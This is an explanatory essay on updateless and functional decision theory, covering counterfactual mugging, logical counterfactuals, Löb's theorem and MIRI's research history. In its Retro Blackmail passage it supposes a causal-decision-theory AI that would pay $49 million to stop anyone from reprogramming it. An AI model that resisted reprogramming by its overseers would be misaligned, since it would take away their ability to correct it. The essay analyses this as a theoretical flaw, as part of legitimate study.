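UDT departs from ordinary updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects outcomes in worlds where it doesn't make that observation. This happens in counterfactual mugging because, in the world where the coin landed heads, the predictor works out how the agent would respond to tails.

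MacAskill (2019), though a careful critic, misses this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a note on MIRI's later theory, functional decision theory (FDT). He considers someone who used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill says that maximising expected utility by the person's earlier beliefs would mean choosing avocado. Demski correctly replied that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to eat whichever he turns out to prefer, which is hummus.

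### UDT1.1

In February 2010 Dai reported a flaw in UDT1. In his example, the predictor tells you that it has made a copy of you and numbered the two of you 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each of you must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if you choose differently and nothing if you choose the same.

Dai didn't think the problem was hard in itself, but he wanted to know whether an agent could solve it just by working out what its own output implies about the other copy's. If copy 1 concludes that answering A means copy 2 will also answer A, then by symmetry the same holds for B, and both options look worthless. If it instead concludes that copy 2 will give the opposite answer, A and B look equally good, so it may as well say A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also says A, and neither gets anything. Dai suspected that TDT had the same flaw.

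His repair, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy before it looks at the input. In McAllister's notation, the value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Once the agent has found the best policy, it returns the output that the policy assigns to its actual input. In Dai's game there are four policies. Two of them give both copies the same answer and earn nothing. The other two, "1 says A, 2 says B" and the reverse, earn $10 for each copy. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, and each gives the answer that the chosen policy assigns to its own number.

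McAllister objected on the forum that UDT1 could also solve the game if it had suitable beliefs. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will say B, and copy 2 assumes that copy 1 will say A, then copy 1 does best by saying A and copy 2 by saying B. Another forum member called this cheating, because whoever supplies those beliefs has already picked the strategies. McAllister answered that he was only proving that such an agent exists, and that Dai hadn't explained where mathematical intuition comes from either.

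That is fair as logic, but UDT1.1 requires only the payoff of each policy, which is easy to see here, and it finds the coordinated answer without help. The drawback is the size of the search, since two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs already give 1,048,576 policies.

Dai also concluded that if reasoning about correlated outputs can't be relied on to coordinate two copies that want the same thing, it probably won't lead agents with different goals to a fair outcome. He thought such agents might need an explicit way to merge their preferences.

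### Rival predictors and known payoffs

UDT's answers depend heavily on the prior, the probabilities that the agent held before it observed anything. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated this with a rival to Omega called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Nesov's game, a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects $10,000 × p, so being a payer is better only if p is below about 33%.

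One reply was that meeting Omega gives you strong evidence for Omega and none for No-mega. But an updateless agent is not supposed to use that evidence in this way. If No-mega rewards people for what they would do on meeting Omega, the agent has to weigh No-mega by its prior probability. Others replied that a predictor who rewards payers is just as easy to imagine, so the two should roughly cancel out. Perhaps they do, but that is a guess about the prior, and UDT doesn't specify where the prior should come from.

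MacAskill argues against paying. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the act that brings you the most when you are certain what each act will bring. After the coin lands tails, you know that paying loses you $100 and refusing loses you nothing, so paying violates the principle.

MacAskill gives an example against FDT that also applies to UDT's standard. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking Left and burning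 to death, which he considers worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

The advice follows from the probabilities you had before you saw the bomb. A policy of taking Right when you see the bomb costs you $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left costs you nothing but kills you in one case out of a trillion trillion. Left is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than about $100 trillion trillion.

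A member of MIRI's staff replied by comparing MacAskill's example to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for boarding. The comparison is weak, because the passengers didn't know the plane would crash, while you can see the bomb. The same person gave a better argument, in which a predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. The loser can back out after the toss, but the predictor will honour your win only if it predicts that you would have paid after a loss. If you are willing to pay, you gain an average of 50 cents a bet. Anyone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will back out after a loss, so the predictor will never pay them when they win.

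This shows that following the principle can lead to large losses, but not that paying after losing the coin toss is rational. MacAskill would evaluate characters and acts separately, so a payer can be the right sort of person to be even though the payment is the wrong act. That is close to the middle position on Newcomb's problem and is awkward in the same way.

Demski defends UDT by arguing that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do on average when they come to face it that way. By that standard, taking Left is the better policy. MacAskill replies that he sees no reason to judge choices by the prior. The disagreement resembles the one over Yudkowsky's Gloria. UDT is optimal by its own standard almost by definition, so Demski and MacAskill are disagreeing about whether to use that standard.

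The bomb case also depends on what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw no bomb, your response to seeing one didn't affect the prediction, and under UDT you should take Right. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. One commenter pointed out that UDT in effect makes an agent altruistic towards its copies. Someone who cares only about the person now looking at the bomb has a reason to take Right that UDT can't represent. The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to people, who are plausibly selfish in this way, but much less of a problem for an AI, whose designers needn't give it such values.

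The two sides have hardly changed their positions since. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that if a problem stipulates that you and the predictor are computing the same function, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem follows. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the two main complaints, that the theory is too vague to give real advice and that the advice people attribute to it is absurd.

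### A digit of pi

Nesov raised a harder question in September 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is even and rewarding would-be payers if it is odd. Until you work out the digit, the two cases seem equally likely, and being a payer is again worth $4,950. Once you have worked it out, you know that the other case was impossible. A reader asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the predictor used the 10,000th positive integer, or simply 0. Hardly anyone would hand over $100 on the grounds that 0 is even, but it is hard to say at what point between the digit of pi and 0 the reason for paying stops applying.

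*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) describes an AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a program that will face the mugging with all the computing power it needs, and its only decision is whether the program should pay. Making the program pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should do it. The argument suggests that a reflectively consistent agent would have to go on paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, for the sake of a world it knows is impossible.

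One forum contributor argued for keeping the money, because an agent needs to set aside only the knowledge that distinguishes it from the other versions of itself with which it is coordinating. With a coin, that knowledge is a single bit, heads or tails. But every version of you can calculate the same digit of pi, so none of them has to set it aside, and you can refuse to pay. A commenter on the 2012 post went further and denied that the problem was well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to know what you would have done after verifying that it was even, and nobody could correctly verify that.

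*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the view that an agent too weak to calculate the digit should pay. This seems sensible, but it makes the right answer depend on the agent's computing power, and an agent might do better by choosing not to calculate the digit.

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises the same difficulty with two agents. One wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and a digit of pi has put the paperclip agent in charge of the universe. It can make 10^10 paperclips, or hand control to its rival, which can make 10^20 staples. Had the digit been different, the staple agent would have faced the same choice with the roles reversed. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that the winner should hand over control, because each would prefer an even chance of 10^20 to an even chance of 10^10. The problem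 is whether the paperclip agent should keep to that bargain now that it knows it has won. In the forum discussion, one participant changed sides more than once before admitting to not knowing the right decision, and the other reported being in "a similar state."

### Dai's doubts and the commitment reading

Dai eventually more or less stopped working on decision theory and turned to studying philosophical method. The problems he listed as still open included how people should reason about correlations between their own decisions and other people's when they can't treat those decisions as well-defined mathematical problems. Another was how to define logical counterfactuals, statements about what would follow if a computation gave an output that it cannot in fact give. He wrote that UDT shows decision theory to be "more puzzling than ever". He did not adopt FDT as the solution either. According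 to Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in LessWrong's wiki entry, Dai rejects FDT's use of causal diagrams for logical counterfactuals and hopes for a method closer to EDT's conditional probabilities.

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, from July 2026, proposes avoiding part of the dispute by giving up the claim that paying Nesov's predictor is rational. In its first example, a predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay it $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it if it had expected you to refuse. If you could precommit to refusing, you should. Schmied generalises this into a single commitment that you can make today, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays Nesov's predictor, and can admit that each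 act is irrational when the time comes.

This is close to MacAskill's view, which evaluates characters and acts separately, but Schmied thinks it handles the mugging better. If the coin was deterministic, heads was never a real possibility. Someone who learns this before asking which character is best has no reason to choose the one that pays. Someone who had already made the general commitment is still bound by it.

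The proposal makes UDT's advice easier to accept, but it doesn't solve the technical problems. To work out what it would have been good to commit to, you still need a prior and a way to reason about outputs that a computation won't produce, and the digit of pi is as puzzling as before. Schmied calls the research on these questions an attempt to find out what the commitment covers. He doesn't hold the commitment view himself, and argues in his sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* that the full theory makes sense only with claims about what exists. Dai objected to the concession about rationality. Until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should simply do what is rational at all times, he didn't want to say that they should force their future selves to be irrational.

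## MIRI's versions of the two theories, from 2014

MIRI's researchers worked on these problems because they were concerned about artificial intelligence. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that a system much smarter than people could cause a catastrophe by deciding badly at a critical moment, and that testing could not rule this out because the system would meet situations its designers had never imagined. They cited an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used its tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

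Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition that would identify an agent's best act, given a description of the agent and its world. The definition did not have to be a program anyone could run. They thought that anyone who can't define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build a machine that approximates it.

### Blackmail and self-repair

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show that even a clever CDT agent would only partly repair its own way of deciding.

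In the first, a rich AI trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly writes a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is out, the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is sure to pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released would rather lose $100 million than at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

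A CDT agent that foresaw this would rewrite itself to refuse, if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code. In the second case, Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, but the agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. Rewriting itself has no causal effect on the old copy that the researcher is studying, so the agent expects the same chance of blackmail either way, and if it is blackmailed, it would rather be free to pay. If the agent is certain that the copy would not make the change, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from reprogramming it to refuse.

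So a CDT agent repairs itself only for problems that begin after the repair. To exploit this, a blackmailer would need the agent's original code and great skill at prediction. An AI's programmers would have the code and might come close to having the skill.

### Policies and logical counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein take two ideas from UDT. One is policy selection, as in UDT1.1. The agent compares "pay if blackmailed" with "refuse if blackmailed" without first taking into account that the virus is out. A CDT agent that selects policies this way refuses in the first case but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because even its policy has no causal effect on the old copy.

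The other idea deals with the researcher's old copy. As in TDT, the agent chooses its algorithm's output everywhere, including in that copy. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached this idea independently. The idea requires logical counterfactuals, which philosophers call counterpossibles.

Some logical counterfactuals seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that we can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve). That description would still seem right after someone had proved that P does not equal NP. But in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so we can't use logic alone to explain why this description is better than any other.

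Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt at a formal account uses a diagram with a node for each algorithm, much like TDT's. As in TDT, it is difficult to decide which algorithms to link, and how strongly. For example, an opponent might do what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They had no general rule for how a change to one algorithm's node should affect the others.

### Choosing by proof

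Their second attempt does without the diagram. It builds on a model that Slepnev published in 2011, in which the world is a program that contains the agent and outputs a utility. As Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes it, the agent works like this:

1. For each act a, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order. For each utility u, it checks whether there is a proof that "if I do a, utility is u".
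2. It records the first u for which there is a proof.
3. It takes the act with the highest recorded u.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Nobody could build the agent, because it needs an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof. But the agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because if the world program runs its algorithm in several places, a proof about the result will cover all of them.

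Soares and Fallenstein use a variant that tries the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to one of them. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, scoring 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. It first looks for an act that provably yields 3 and finds none, because the copy always makes the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

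The method fails if outcomes are random, or if the axioms are too weak to prove what an act leads to. Being a good predictor can also hurt the agent. In a game of Slepnev's, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the total is at most 10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who has heard that the agent predicts people very well writes 9, and the agent, foreseeing this, writes 1. Yudkowsky had left open the same question of who gets to commit first.

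### Five dollars or ten

A worse problem appears in a simple choice that any theory should get right. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a simplified agent that looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is more than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. If it searches long enough, it always takes the $5.

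The reason is Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
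4. So if P has a proof, P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, because it can reason about the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has proved nothing false, so further thought won't correct its mistake. It leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields $0, which is true only because it leaves the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that the fuller agent described above can make the same mistake if it knows its own search order and checks "$10 yields $0" before "$10 yields $10".

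Nesov proposed a repair known as playing chicken with the universe. Before its normal search, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some act, and if there is, it takes that act immediately. Provided that arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. This rules out a proof of the spurious result "if I take the $10, I get $0". Combined with the proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10", it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent therefore finds only the correct values and takes the $10.

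Benson-Tilsen proved that simple agents of this kind, if they know their search order, can be sure of the best result only by searching in a way equivalent to Nesov's rule. They must first check the highest possible utility for every act. The version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* does this, so it avoids the trap when it reasons about itself, but it can still go wrong when it reasons about other programs. Suppose High has utility 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and you ask which output would be best for a program that always outputs Low. The method may choose Medium, because "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is vacuously true when the program never outputs Medium.

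Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent protects itself by sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent free to delete the rule would keep it, so the agent may not be reflectively consistent. An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected utility conditional on taking it requires dividing by zero. A rule that makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

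The chicken rule can also cause a bad choice. Suppose one act pays $10, or nothing if there is a proof that the agent won't take it. A second act always pays $5. The agent can prove that it would take the first act only if the chicken rule made it do so, which would require a proof that it won't take that act. It concludes that the first act would pay nothing, and takes the $5. No such proof exists, so the first act would have paid $10.

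Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists, or even that the questions it would answer are meaningful.

### Functional decision theory

The philosopher Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares presented MIRI's next version to philosophers without waiting for such a theory. They gave the paper at a workshop, as Soares and Levinstein (2017), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published the final version, Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would have the best results. In the notation used for CDT above, the 2017 formula is

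EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × U(A, S)

G is a diagram of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision function given that diagram and the probabilities P. A CDT agent intervenes on its act, while an FDT agent intervenes on this output.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Everything that changes with the function's output subjunctively depends on it. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. The colours of that calculator and one in Tokyo don't depend on each other in either sense if both just happen to be pink.

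FDT takes the diagram and the intervention on a computation from TDT, and the treatment of observations from UDT. When an FDT agent sees something new, it intervenes on a different node, the one for its function's output on that input, instead of revising its probabilities. The published formula chooses an act for the input received, as UDT1 does. In a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does, and that the difference matters in some problems with several agents. Dai's game with two numbered copies is one such problem.

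### Death on Olympus and the termite letter

Soares and Levinstein wanted cases with less disputed answers than Newcomb's problem, and built them from Death in Damascus. In one, which they take from Arif Ahmed, Death perfectly predicts which of two cities you will choose, unless you pay $1 for a truly random coin and flip it to decide. Surviving is worth $1,000. You certainly die without the coin, while with it you have an even chance of living, which is worth $499 after the coin's cost. A CDT agent refuses the coin because, whatever it believes about where Death is, it values going to at least one of the cities at $500 or more.

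In Death on Olympus, there is no coin, but you can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you talk with the gods first, which is worth $1,501 to you. The payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than going to either city wherever Death is, so both cities causally dominate it. A CDT agent therefore never climbs, and it dies with nothing in one of the cities. EDT and FDT agents both expect Death to be wherever they choose to go. They compare $0 for each city with $500 for climbing, so they climb.

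Soares and Levinstein consider this a decisive objection to CDT, but a committed causal theorist can reject that conclusion. An agent on its way up knows that Death is on Olympus, and according to CDT it would get $1,000 by turning back. The same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who accepts it there can accept it here. The case does make the harm of following CDT easier to see, since a CDT agent knows in advance that its choice will get it killed for nothing.

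XOR Blackmail, a case against EDT, adapts one from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it has them, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying means losing $1,000 and refusing means losing $1,000,000, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses, since paying has no effect on termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because its output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

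Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. People who would refuse to pay lose an average of $10,000. People who would pay lose the same $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the predictor, because they get the letter whenever their house is sound. An evidential theorist can reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less. The case counts against EDT only if you also include the people who never receive a letter, as UDT's defenders want to do when judging any choice.

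Another of the paper's cases, Murder Lesion, shows that FDT's verdicts depend on the diagram. Shooting a despot is worth 10 if you hit and −30 if you miss, and not shooting is worth 0. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Soares and Levinstein first have to decide how the lesion works, because nothing in the brain can change what a mathematical function outputs. In their version, the lesion sometimes overrides the function. When the function is in control, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and an FDT agent shoots. They admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, much as defenders of CDT do with Newcomb's problem.

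### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

Soares and Levinstein concede that there is no full theory of logical counterfactuals, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as linked, and that FDT needs such a theory to succeed. They add that the answers are clear without it in the cases they discuss. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this gap FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason easily about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This helps somewhat when an agent hasn't yet worked out its choice, but less when it already knows what it will choose.

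Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem is narrower than either side supposes. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. "My decision algorithm outputs one box" can mean that the particular function I now run outputs one box, which is impossible if it really outputs two. It can also mean that whatever algorithm I have outputs one box, which is possible because I could have had a different algorithm. Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, so the second reading suits them, and Kocurek thinks it is enough to produce FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus.

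This approach works less well against a twin. If I had run a different algorithm, a predictor who studied me would have noticed, but a twin on Neptune would still have run the old one. And an AI that can read its own source code may know exactly which function it runs. Kocurek accepts that FDT still needs counterpossibles for such agents, which are the ones MIRI had in mind.

Kocurek doesn't think this is hopeless. Schwarz had worried that supposing something impossible would break the laws of probability, since a contradiction would make both a statement and its negation certain. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" needn't mean what the theorist's does. On his approach, supposing the impossible amounts to reinterpreting one's own terms, and the probabilities still obey the usual laws in the theorist's language. This answers Schwarz's formal worry but leaves open which reinterpretations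 are reasonable. Kocurek says that depends on context and that his theory is incomplete.

### The end of MIRI's programme

MIRI ended this research before anyone had filled the gap. The foundations of agency had been its main research focus from 2013, but it turned to more engineering-heavy work in 2017, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications were now its top priorities. That June, MIRI said that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. It explained that AI had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered keeping the team as a separate group under its sponsorship, but decided against it.

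Work on related questions has continued elsewhere. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may be linked because they compute related functions. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. The definition assumes that the players already agree on how to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds a variable to causal models to represent the agent's decision theory, and separates the agent's expectations from the objective ones. The modeller still chooses the causal arrows, for instance by assuming that a lesion affects neither the agent's decision theory nor its picture of the world.
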